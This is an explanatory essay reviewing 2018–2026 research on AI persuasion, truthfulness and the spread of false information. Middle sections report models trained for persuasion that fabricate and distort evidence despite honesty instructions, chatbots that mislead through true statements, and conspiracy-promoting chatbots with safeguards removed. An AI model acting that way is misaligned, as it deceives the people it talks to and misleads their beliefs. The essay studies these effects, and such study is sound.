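*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025) reports the largest test with real people. Its experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Most participants chatted with a model that argued for an assigned position, and rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. A language model with web access then rated the accuracy of 466,769 factual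 claims from the conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

One of their methods closely matched the calculation above. They trained a reward model, which scores another model's output, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far each reply would move the listener. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies (20 in the last study) and sent the one with the highest predicted score. With two of Meta's open Llama models, this increased the average change in opinion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. If the accuracy of candidate replies had a standard deviation of 15 points (an invented figure), that fall would imply an r of about −0.09, because 1.63 × 15 × 0.09 is 2.2.

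Other changes to the models had larger effects. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 factual claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

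The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training changed opinions by an average of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conditions. The chatbots in those combinations made 22.1 claims per conversation, compared with 5.6 overall, and 29.7% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% overall. Multiplying these averages gives about 16 accurate claims per conversation, roughly three times the overall figure of 5, and about 7 inaccurate ones, roughly seven times the overall figure of 1.

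Much of the persuasion seems to have come from the number of claims. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of opinion change, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness that the experimental conditions produced. To test whether falsehood itself helped, Hackenburg and colleagues told one large Llama model to use fabricated information. Its claims became less accurate, but it didn't become more persuasive. It did 0.7 points worse, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across the conditions, inaccurate claims also had no significant persuasive advantage after controlling for the total number of claims.

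Inaccuracy therefore seems to be a by-product of making many claims. A chatbot that needs 25 facts for its case may use the well-established ones first and then fall back on weaker ones. The fabrication test was fairly weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A model that fabricated much more might have persuaded either more or fewer people.

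If the volume of claims is what persuades people, developers could remove many of the errors without losing much persuasive power. They would have to do so deliberately, because a reward model trained only on opinion change isn't trained to score accurate claims above inaccurate ones. But training on persuasive material does not always reduce accuracy. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points, although the models didn't become reliably more persuasive.

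### Training on simulated audiences

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models on an audience's reactions instead of only choosing among the models' replies. Two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. The model wrote two versions of each item, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, said which they preferred and why. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

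The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, comes from Qwen, whose share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. The same training reduced Llama's share from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though the audience also liked its new posts better. The table gives the percentage of messages with each kind of falsehood before and after training with text feedback.

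| Falsehood | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Five of the six rates rose, which suggests that accuracy and audience response were negatively correlated in most of these settings. But the increases were small in absolute terms, and for social media the average rate across the two models rose by less than half a percentage point. More falsehood also did not always come with more popularity. Qwen's trained sales pitches misrepresented products more often than its untrained ones, but beat them in only 50.5% of comparisons.

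Some of the falsehoods were minor. One article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model's post put the number at 80. A pitch for a watch case said it was silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. GPT-4o flagged the falsehoods, and human annotators who checked 20 social media posts disagreed with it on two. An error rate of one in ten is high compared with the rates in the table, although errors that affected trained and untrained models equally would not produce a rise.

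A more serious limitation is that the simulated audience saw only the two competing messages, so it could not check a death toll against the article. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could use outside knowledge and penalise fabrications, which might reduce the problem.

Simulated readers can also prefer different things from real readers. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, used experiments from 2013 to 2015 in which the website Upworthy randomly assigned readers different headlines for the same article. They asked models which of two headlines got more clicks. A model about the size of El and Zou's was right 53.7% of the time, little better than chance, and Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 was right 72.1% of the time. After training on real clicks, the small model reached 86.5%. Before that training, it had favoured headlines phrased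 as questions, which got fewer clicks. A system tuned on simulated people may therefore learn what a language model expects people to like. It is unknown whether this makes it more or less truthful than one tuned on real people.

### When the audience can't check

The closest follow-up to El and Zou's work also used an AI audience, but measured the effect of falsehood more directly. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence that the juror, another AI model, could not see. The prosecutor earned a reward for raising the juror's stated probability of conviction over three rounds of argument.

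The models playing the prosecutor were told to be honest about what they presented, but within 100 training steps they went from inventing about one piece of evidence per case to inventing more than six. Against a sceptical juror, who began at 10%, the smaller model's average gain rose from 49 percentage points to 86. Models trained against the sceptical juror used false information in nearly every case, compared with 73% of cases for those trained against a neutral one.

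Wei and colleagues then analyzed 8,800 transcripts to see which tactics correlated with a higher final probability of conviction, controlling for the strength of each case and for differences between models and prompts. Inventing evidence, distorting real evidence and telling the juror outright what to believe had some of the strongest positive correlations. Some honest tactics, such as logical argument, also correlated positively, but the reward did not favor them for being honest.

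Training also made the models worse at recognising their own fabrications. Later versions labelled fabricated statements as true facts about the case more often than earlier versions did, so some of the false evidence was closer to error than to lying. Wei and colleagues could train the models to detect fabrications almost perfectly, but this hardly changed how often they used misleading tactics.

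These results seem to conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that fabrication added nothing. One possible explanation is that a chatbot arguing about taxation can always find another true fact, whereas a prosecutor with a short list of evidence soon runs out. Another is that the juror knew only what it heard about the case in the game, while British adults already knew something about British politics. AI jurors may also be easier to fool than people. If the first two explanations are right, r should be lowest on subjects where true facts are scarce and the audience can't check claims, such as a crime with few witnesses.

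Not all tests of specially trained models on human readers measure accuracy. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, gave 835 people in the United States texts on ten political questions, including whether the penny should stay in circulation. Their base model refused to make texts more persuasive until they had trained it on conspiracy websites. Further training on persuasive arguments made its texts more persuasive by 0.30 standard deviations. A last stage, which trained it to prefer arguments that had changed more minds, added only 0.03. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, by contrast, selecting replies for predicted audience response increased persuasion, while imitating successful conversations did not. Developers therefore can't assume that a given tuning method will increase persuasion, and where it doesn't, the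 best-of-n calculation gives no reason to expect a change in accuracy.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, Costello and colleagues directly compared how persuasive truth and falsehood are. The January 2026 version of their paper covered the first three experiments, which all used GPT-4o. The July version, retitled *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, added a fourth with newer models and is the source of all the figures here.

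Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it on a 100-point scale, and then chatted with a model that argued either for or against it. Only people who gave ratings between 25 and 75 took part. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true. In the first two experiments the models were allowed to invent evidence, and in the third they had to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

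| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief after arguments for the theory | Fall in belief after arguments against it | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only the truth | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

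When the models could lie, the two sides were about equally persuasive on average, but large changes in belief were more common on the truthful side. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. The misleading chatbot persuaded many people that the theory might have some truth to it, while the accurate one persuaded a smaller number to give it up almost entirely.

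Human persuaders may be more persuasive when they are right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people arguing for a true answer succeeded 65% of the time, significantly more often than people arguing for a false one. AI persuaders were more successful overall than human ones.

The sign of r also depends on which response a developer tunes for. In the first two experiments, neither the accurate nor the misleading chatbot had an advantage in average change in belief, but participants rated the misleading one more highly, judging its arguments stronger, its information newer and its manner less adversarial. In the first experiment, it also increased their trust in AI more than the accurate chatbot did. Costello and colleagues suggest this may be because people had chosen theories they half believed, so the misleading chatbot was agreeing with them.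 A company that tuned its chatbot on user ratings could therefore make it less truthful on such subjects.

Arguments against the false theory changed people's willingness to share much more than arguments for it did. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote one imaginary social media post before the conversation and another after it, and said how likely they would be to publish each. After arguments against the theory, the percentage of people willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 24 points, and the percentage willing to publish one opposing it rose by 22. After arguments for the theory, the percentage willing to publish a supporting post rose by no more than 9 points with any model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. One explanation is that people are more careful about what they say in public because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation.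 The experiment measured only what people said they would publish.

Costello and colleagues also tried to undo the false beliefs. Participants who had heard the case for a theory read a notice that the AI might have used fabricated information, and a second chatbot then rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered their belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. In the second, one participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10 after the correction. The new beliefs could evidently be changed by further persuasion. But the correction came straight after the deception, from a chatbot with a transcript of it, which is rarely possible outside an experiment. These results also don't show how long either effect lasts.

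### What a truth-only instruction can do

Telling the chatbot to use only the truth cut its power to mislead by roughly two thirds and hardly affected its power to correct. The drop was partly because, in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to argue for the theory, the chatbot did not really try to, and often ended up arguing against it as it went through accurate facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points in those conversations. When the chatbot did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the standard version's power to mislead.

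A chatbot can mislead people with true statements, a practice known as paltering. For example, a chatbot arguing that aircraft spray harmful chemicals could truthfully say that some governments have experimented with cloud seeding, that aircraft trails can last for hours, and that officials have lied about secret programmes. A listener may then draw a false conclusion that the chatbot never stated. Belief in the theory rose by 11.5 points even in the quarter of the standard model's conversations with the highest accuracy scores.

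Tuning could therefore make the overall message more misleading even if the share of true claims stays the same or rises. Hackenburg and colleagues scored each claim separately, so their scores would not show this.

The fourth experiment tested four leading models of early 2026, again with permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23 points, and 41% of its supporting claims were false. Grok 4 raised belief by 21 points with 82% false claims, and Gemini 3 Pro by 16 points with 89%. Among these three, the models that made a smaller share of false claims were more persuasive. They differ in too many other ways for this to prove much, but it fits the idea that falsehood is not what makes these systems persuasive.

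Unlike the other three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in only 21% of conversations, while it argued against it in 63% and refused in 16%. People's belief in their theory fell by 14 points after they talked to it, although the researchers had told it to promote the theory. A developer can therefore build something like a truth constraint into a model, but ordinary safeguards did not provide one in the other three models.

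### Honest systems and dishonest rivals

A truth constraint affects only the systems that have one, and systems without one are easy to make. Hackenburg and colleagues' smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, could run on modest hardware. Using the reward model to select its replies raised its average effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The best-of-n calculation gives a rough idea of how much audience response a company loses by being honest. Suppose two companies each write 20 drafts, and one of them throws out the less accurate half before testing the rest. If accuracy and response are unrelated, the honest company is choosing the best of 10 drafts, which on average scores 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for response, instead of 1.87. It can close the gap by writing 40 drafts, which is easy with AI. If the correlation r between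 accuracy and response is −0.3, the honest company loses more, because the drafts it discards include many of the most popular ones. It then needs about 80 drafts to match its rival's 20, and if the rival also writes 80, it falls behind again.

Wei and colleagues' results suggest that curbing misleading tactics can greatly limit how much more persuasive a model becomes through training. Penalising these tactics during training cut their number by more than half, but the models' persuasive effect grew by only about a quarter, compared with about three quarters for the smaller model without a penalty. The penalty reduced bullying of the juror more than distortion of the evidence. Listing the forbidden tactics in the prompt sacrificed less persuasiveness, but its benefit faded as training for persuasion continued. A company that judged its models only by audience response would have a reason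 to drop the penalty.

Costello and colleagues' experiments give more hope for contests where one side is defending the truth. Their accurate chatbot persuaded people about as well when it was told to say only true things as when it wasn't. An honest debunker should therefore be about as good as an unconstrained liar at changing beliefs, and better at influencing what people post. Costello and colleagues think debunking might have an advantage if bots for the two sides competed, but they didn't test this. In their experiments, the correction always came last and came with an admission from the researchers that the first chatbot might have lied. This advantage also wouldn't help an honest seller whose rival exaggerates the quality of a similar product.

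Outside rules can make dishonesty riskier or more difficult. American law prohibits deceptive sales practices, and OpenAI's systems rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o-mini on election material. Such rules are much harder to enforce against an anonymous propagandist who runs an open model at home.

### An experiment to settle the sign

To determine the sign of r, researchers would need an experiment in which real people respond to drafts that nobody has selected. A model would write 20 drafts on each of many topics, including some where readers can check the claims and some where they can't. The truth would favour the model's assigned side on half of the topics. Before anyone else saw the drafts, fact-checkers would score each one twice, once for its separate claims and once for its overall impression, to catch paltering (misleading people with true statements). Each reader would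 then get one draft at random. The researchers would record belief change, ratings and sharing separately, and calculate r for each measure within each topic, because some topics are more appealing than others however anyone writes about them.

The experiment would have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1, researchers would need about 780 drafts even if they knew each draft's effect exactly. In practice, they would have to estimate each effect from readers whose reactions vary widely. Suppose the drafts' true effects on belief had a standard deviation of 2 points, and individual reactions to the same draft had a standard deviation of 20. With 100 readers per draft, the noise in each estimate would be as large as the real differences between drafts. They would then need twice as many drafts and more than 150,000 readers, about double the number in Hackenburg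 and colleagues' experiments.

Clicks would be easier to study because the data already exist. Jung and An used 7,820 pairs of Upworthy headlines. The headlines in each pair led to the same article, but one clearly got more clicks. Fact-checkers could compare each headline with its article to estimate whether r is positive or negative for clicks, without recruiting any readers.

The final stage would test whether tuning changes the sign. Researchers would train the model on the winning drafts for several rounds, with and without a penalty for falsehood, and try each version on new readers and new subjects. Accuracy might rise at first, as the model learned to write clearly and use good evidence, and then fall once it could improve the response only by making things up. If so, developers would need to know how much tuning it takes before accuracy starts to fall.

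## Are false ideas passed on more than true ones?

A message can persuade a reader who never passes it on. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, arguments against a conspiracy theory changed what people said they would post far more than arguments for it did, but the posts were hypothetical. Twitter's archive records what people actually posted. It also shows selection with almost no transformation, because a retweet repeats the original word for word. Language models reword what they pass on, which raises the problem of transformation.

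### False news on Twitter

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, traced about 126,000 rumour cascades on Twitter from 2006 to 2017, involving about 3 million people. A cascade consists of a tweet that makes a claim and all the retweets that descend from it. Each claim had been investigated by at least one of six fact-checking organisations.

False claims spread further and faster than true ones. True claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of cascades of false claims routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True claims also took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Influential accounts don't explain the gap, because the people who spread false claims had fewer followers and tweeted less. After controlling for such differences, Vosoughi and colleagues found that false claims were 70% more likely to be retweeted. Automated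 accounts sped up true and false claims about equally.

Novelty may be part of the reason. The team compared rumours with a sample of tweets that users had seen in the previous 60 days, and the false rumours differed more from those tweets than the true ones did. Replies to false rumours also contained more words of surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones contained more words of sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. Vosoughi and colleagues don't claim to have shown that novelty causes retweets.

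A moderate difference in the chance of a retweet is enough to produce very large differences in reach. Suppose each person who posts a true claim prompts 0.5 retweets on average, and each person who posts a false one prompts 0.85, which is 70% more. If m is that average, the expected size of a cascade is:

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m)

This gives 2 people for the true claim and 6.7 for the false one. The relative gap widens with every step from the original tweet, and at the tenth step the false claim has about 200 times as many expected retweets as the true one (1.7¹⁰).

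Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalysed the Twitter data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*. Vosoughi and colleagues had reported that false cascades were deeper and broader than true ones, with more person-to-person spread, but large cascades are usually deeper and broader regardless of content. When Juul and Ugander compared true and false cascades of the same size, the differences in shape disappeared. Differences between videos, images, news and petitions remained under the same comparison, so the method can detect differences in shape where they exist.

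False news is therefore more infectious, but it doesn't seem to spread through the network in a different pattern from true news. Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?* quotes Ugander's view that demoting accounts with many followers, or flagging posts that have passed through long chains, would slow true and false news equally. The pattern of spread is also less certain than the number of shares. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) points out that Twitter credits every retweet to the original poster, so researchers have to infer who retweeted whom.

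Making people less likely to pass on each falsehood might work. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) cites an analysis in which reminders to think about accuracy cut people's intention to share misinformation by about 10% and hardly changed their intention to share mainstream news. In the example above, a cut of that size would lower m from 0.85 to 0.765 and the average false cascade from 6.7 people to 4.3, a fall of more than a third. However, the effect on what people actually share may be smaller than the effect on their intentions.

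### Which stories fact-checkers choose

Fact-checkers don't check most true news, such as a report that a city council has approved a library budget, so the true claims in the Twitter data are ones that somebody had reason to doubt. According to *Fact-check?* (2026), only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes's rate their claim true or mostly true. Across 39 fact-checking organisations, 8% of articles rate their claim simply "true".

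This kind of selection could make true and false rumours appear to spread differently when they don't. Suppose there are 1,000 true and 1,000 false rumours, and in each group 100 get 1,000 shares and the other 900 get 10. Both groups average 109 shares. Fact-checkers then investigate 100 of each. They choose true rumours at random, but half of the false ones they choose have 1,000 shares, because a popular falsehood seems more urgent. The false rumours they investigate average 505 shares, while the true ones still average 109. If fact-checkers confirmed true rumours only when they were widely shared, the bias would run the other way.

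To address this objection, Vosoughi and colleagues had three students check a second sample of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered. False claims again spread further, which is good evidence that the choices of fact-checkers didn't create the result. But the second sample was picked by an algorithm designed to detect rumours, so it too left out most ordinary news. The finding applies to contested claims and can't be extended to everything true that people tell one another.

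Measuring spread by cascade is also a problem, because many people can tweet the same claim independently and each starts a new cascade. In the Twitter data, a larger proportion of true rumours than of false ones had more than 1,000 cascades. If 2,000 people each start a cascade of 10 about a true story, and 200 people each start one of 17 about a false story, the false story has larger cascades but reaches only 3,400 people, compared with 20,000 for the true one. An earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook, by Adrien Friggeri and colleagues, found more shares per rumour for true ones. Vosoughi and colleagues set it aside because it was smaller, predated the growth of false news after 2013, and counted shares, which need not mean deeper, broader or faster spread. But total shares are a better guide to which ideas gain holders than the depth of a single cascade.

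### How much of the news is false

Even if people are more likely to pass on a false story than a true one, false stories can still be rare. If 2% of new stories were false and each reached 1.7 times as many people as a true one, false stories would make up about 3.4% of what people saw.

Estimates of the share of tweets that spread fake news vary widely with what researchers count. *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election* found that fake news accounted for 10% of tweets that linked to a news outlet in the five months before the vote. *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* found only 4,888 shares of known fake-news links among 60 million tweets about the 2017 French election, or about 1 in 12,000. The French figure includes tweets with no link at all, and it depends on a list compiled by *Le Monde* that may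 have missed many false stories. The fake stories on the list averaged 27.3 shares each, compared with 7.1 for the articles that debunked them. This compares false stories only with their corrections, which are usually duller and of little interest to anyone who never heard the original.

### Ranking by engagement

Most people see posts in an order chosen by an algorithm, which puts first the posts it predicts they will click on, watch, like or share. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research showing that sensational, moralising and toxic posts, and posts hostile to a rival group, get more engagement than others. A field experiment supports a causal link between toxicity and engagement. These qualities don't make a post false, but they are easier to give to an invented post than to a true one.

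Ranking turns a small difference in engagement into a larger difference in exposure, because a feed shows only the top of the list. Suppose 5% of posts are false and their engagement scores average 0.3 standard deviations higher than those of true posts. If the platform shows each user the top 10% of posts, about 8% of the posts shown will be false, and if it shows only the top 1%, about 10% will be. If true posts had the same advantage instead, about 2% of the top 1% would be false.

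Stray and colleagues tested five alternative ranking systems on 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election. A browser extension used one of the systems to rearrange their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. Some systems promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, or that both Republicans and Democrats would probably value, and one inserted news from 95 credible sources. Taken together, the new systems reduced the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. They had no detectable effect on what people knew about the news. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly, so a platform wouldn't necessarily lose its audience by ranking differently.

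The experiment is weaker evidence about false posts. It didn't measure how far they spread, and participants probably saw too little misleading content for its removal to change much. It also altered only the participants' feeds. If a platform changed the ranking for everyone, people who write for engagement would have a reason to write differently. That effect is probably larger, but a browser extension can't reproduce it.

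Crowd-written notes have a more direct effect. On X, volunteers can attach a correction to a misleading post, and the platform displays it if raters find it helpful. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) compared the spread of posts before and after a note appeared with that of similar posts without notes. Across seven sets of posts, the estimates imply that a displayed note cut further reposting by roughly two thirds. Before the notes appeared, the posts that received them had been spreading faster than the comparison posts. This tendency to correct what is already popular also complicates the fact-checking data.

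Notes have an advantage over separate fact-checking articles because they appear on the false post itself. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) found that people who took part in spreading false stories hardly ever interacted with posts containing the fact-checks. But posts get most of their reposts early, so a late note has a limited effect. If 80% of a post's spread happened before its note appeared, cutting the rest by two thirds would reduce the total by only 13%.

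### Language models as retellers

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave an early version of ChatGPT stories that psychologists had used in experiments with people. The model shortened each story, then shortened its own summary twice. The researchers recorded which details remained.

| Details kept more often | Details dropped more often | Gap in share kept |
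|---|---|---|
| Consistent with gender stereotypes | Inconsistent with them | 6 points |
| Negative events | Positive events | 12 points |
| Social information, such as an affair | Other information, such as the weather | 32 points |
| Threats, such as a shoe strap that sprains ankles | Other statements about the product | 52 points |
| Negative, social or biologically odd details in invented myths | Other details in the myths | 8 points |

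The model also interpreted ambiguous events negatively. In one story a man takes an old woman's bag, which could be help or theft, and most of the summaries described it as theft. People show the same biases. A language model has no evolutionary history to explain them, so Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute its biases to training text that human biases had already filtered.

Most of the change came in the first summary, so one request to a chatbot is enough to produce it. The experiment used a single model from January 2023, one instruction and five chains per story. The stories were also fictional, so the results show which details the model kept but not whether it kept the truth. In a factual report, a warning about a dangerous shoe may well be true and the most useful sentence to keep.

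Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran much longer chains, with 50 steps, six models and 20 starting texts. They measured toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, difficulty and length, and asked whether texts that started far apart ended up close together. To find an attractor, they fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial one:

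final score = I + s × initial score

If s is below 1, repeated passes converge on the attractor's position, I / (1 − s). The attractor's strength is 1 − s. The earlier example of advice about antibiotics follows the same rule, with a position of 25% and a strength of 0.4.

Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor. The strongest was for toxicity, which fell quickly to almost zero. Attractors were weakest when models had to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, stronger when they had to take inspiration from it, and strongest when they had to continue it. Continuing a story leaves a model more room to write what it tends to write than preserving a text's meaning does. Perez and colleagues found support for this in a second test, in which they raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. This strengthened the attractors for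 the two more restrictive tasks but not for the open-ended one, where the model already had plenty of freedom.

One-step tests can miss this drift. In one task, Mistral's model wrote less toxic text than Meta's small Llama 3 after the first step, but after nine steps the Llama texts were much less toxic.

### Chains in which researchers tracked the facts

A polite, readable text of moderate length can be true or false, so these attractors show little about accuracy. Several experiments from 2026 give more direct evidence on this by tracking particular facts.

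In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed an invented news story about a library renovation through 100 copies of a Gemini model, each told to share the important parts with the next. About 9 of the 26 details survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived, but quotations, percentages and hedges disappeared almost immediately. A critic's warning that costs were "likely to increase" can therefore become a flat statement that they will increase, which may be false.

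In a second study, though, confidence rose in some texts and fell in others. Ten texts about artificial sweeteners ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain, and after 100 steps all of them had settled near 4.4 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. This improves accuracy when the source was overconfident and reduces it when the source was properly cautious. Human readers rated texts that had been through the chains as more credible than the originals, although they recalled fewer facts from them.

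Loss on this scale is avoidable. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had models pass on work instructions containing twelve facts, and required each model to reissue the complete message. After six steps, a strong model had preserved at least 97% of the facts in every format tested, while a small model with 1.5 billion parameters had preserved between 61% and 82%. Zeng then replaced one person's name with a wrong one halfway along the small model's chains. The wrong name survived to the end in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format. The test was difficult because nothing else in the message could have revealed the mistake, but many errors in news are just as hard to detect from the text alone.

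Differences in instructions explain much of the disagreement between these studies. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that restrictive prompts and a low temperature reduced distortion in chains of translations. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated an experiment in which AI agents had passed on a rumour faithfully, and found that the agents had been told to be accurate. Without that instruction, the rumour drifted significantly faster.

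A capable model instructed to be complete preserves true and false claims alike, so the transmission term in the Price equation is close to zero. For AI retelling to correct errors, the model therefore needs a source of correction beyond the message, such as its own knowledge or a search.

In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) had four models write short articles about twelve factual matters from a mix of true and false accounts, three-quarters of them false. In one condition, the articles from each round were added to the material for the next. In the other, fresh copies of the original accounts were added instead. By the last round, the complete false claim appeared in 92 of 96 articles when the models' articles were reused, and in 85 of 96 when they were not. But the number of articles that endorsed the claim fell from 22 to 14.

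The models had turned assertions into reports of what others believed. One article about a NASA briefing in Washington stated, "Most community posts place the event in Houston". This gave the next writer both the false city and a reason to mention it. Retelling and endorsement moved in opposite directions, so measuring only one would have been misleading. The effects varied between models and topics, and one of the four models accounted for most of the rise.

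A model that chooses what to share may be more selective. In *MOSAIC* (2025), AI agents on a simulated social network engaged more with factual news than with misinformation, even without fact-checking. This reverses the pattern on Twitter. One suggested reason is that developers train models to avoid uncertain or harmful claims. If so, the result depends on that training and on how well the models recognise falsehoods, which they do best when a claim is already well known to be false.

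### Models that learn from models

Retelling also happens between generations of models, because the text one model writes can become training data for the next. If this happens enough times, it causes model collapse, in which rare words, facts and styles disappear. Some researchers now analyse this collapse with theories developed for human culture.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two language models on model-written text for ten generations and measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. This consistency rose for three generations and then fell, as theories of language evolution predict when learners have to learn a language but never communicate with it. Filtering the text prevented the decline when it kept the 70% that another model could best use to answer questions, draw inferences and write summaries,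 but not when it kept a random 70%. The successful filter selects text that communicates well, so it would also keep a clearly written falsehood.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tracks truth directly and separates two ways of losing it. A copy can omit a fact, or it can preserve a fact that has since stopped being true. Let φ be the chance that new human writing supplies a given fact to the next model, σ the chance that copying preserves it otherwise, and u the chance that the fact changes between generations. The share of facts that the models get right settles at:

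q = φ / (1 − (1 − φ)σ(1 − u))

With φ = 0.3, σ = 0.9 and facts that never change, q is 81%. If a tenth of the facts change in each generation, q falls to 69%. The models still give an answer for 81% of the facts, but for 12% the answer is out of date. These outdated answers were once correct and were copied accurately, so better copying would not fix them. Le tested the formula on language models trained in an invented world of 2,000 facts. For facts that were not among the most common, the formula's predictions were off by no more than 0.03 on average.

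Filtering the training text can make the losses worse. In a simpler test on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, models trained only on earlier models' output kept 20% of the book's rarer words after twelve generations. When Le trained them only on the text that a reference model rated most plausible, they kept 2%. Such a filter works like conformity bias in people, and a true but unusual claim would be among the first things it removed.

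New human writing prevents collapse, but people may stop producing it if asking a model is easier. Le applies Rogers' paradox, which the anthropologist Alan Rogers described in 1988. Suppose the effort of finding something out is worth a fifth as much as the right answer. While the model is right more than 80% of the time, people do better by asking it, so fewer of them investigate for themselves. The supply of new facts then shrinks, and the model's accuracy falls back to 80%, where asking and investigating are equally worthwhile. After counting the effort, people are no better off than they were without the model. They can do better if they check its answers and investigate when one fails, provided that checking takes little enough effort.

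### When truth and retelling part

People who share news have some reason to care whether it is true. *Endogenous Attention and the Spread of False News (Extended Cut)* (2024) presents a theoretical model in which users always share mildly interesting stories at a higher rate when they are true. This may not hold for stories so interesting that people will share them despite a considerable chance that they are false. If the model is right, the Twitter results are compatible with ordinary experience. Most of what people tell one another is about train times, prices and colleagues, where an error soon embarrasses the speaker and an invented version would be no more entertaining. Contested rumours attract more interest, and few readers can check them.

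In the same model, fact-checking can increase the number of false stories that users share. Suppose 40 out of 100 very interesting stories are false, and users share such a story only if they think the chance that it is false is below 35%. At first, they share none. Fact-checkers then flag 10 of the false stories. Of the 90 that remain, 30 are false, or 33%, so users now share all 90, including the 60 true ones. If fact-checkers had flagged 30 of the 40 false stories, users would have shared only 10 false ones.

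A language model told to be complete will repeat a dull truth as readily as an exciting lie. Its accuracy depends on the text it receives and how recently anyone checked that text. If a health authority withdraws a recommended dose, thousands of older pages will still give it, and a model that copies them faithfully will repeat it.

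## Do AI-tuned ideas spread outside experiments?

Most experiments on AI persuasion pay people to read and reply. In ordinary life, a chatbot can persuade only people who are willing to listen, and an idea spreads further only if those people pass it on. The best laboratory and field experiments, both from 2026, give very different results.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with people who argue competitively or professionally. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The table gives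 the change in opinion relative to a non-political chat.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
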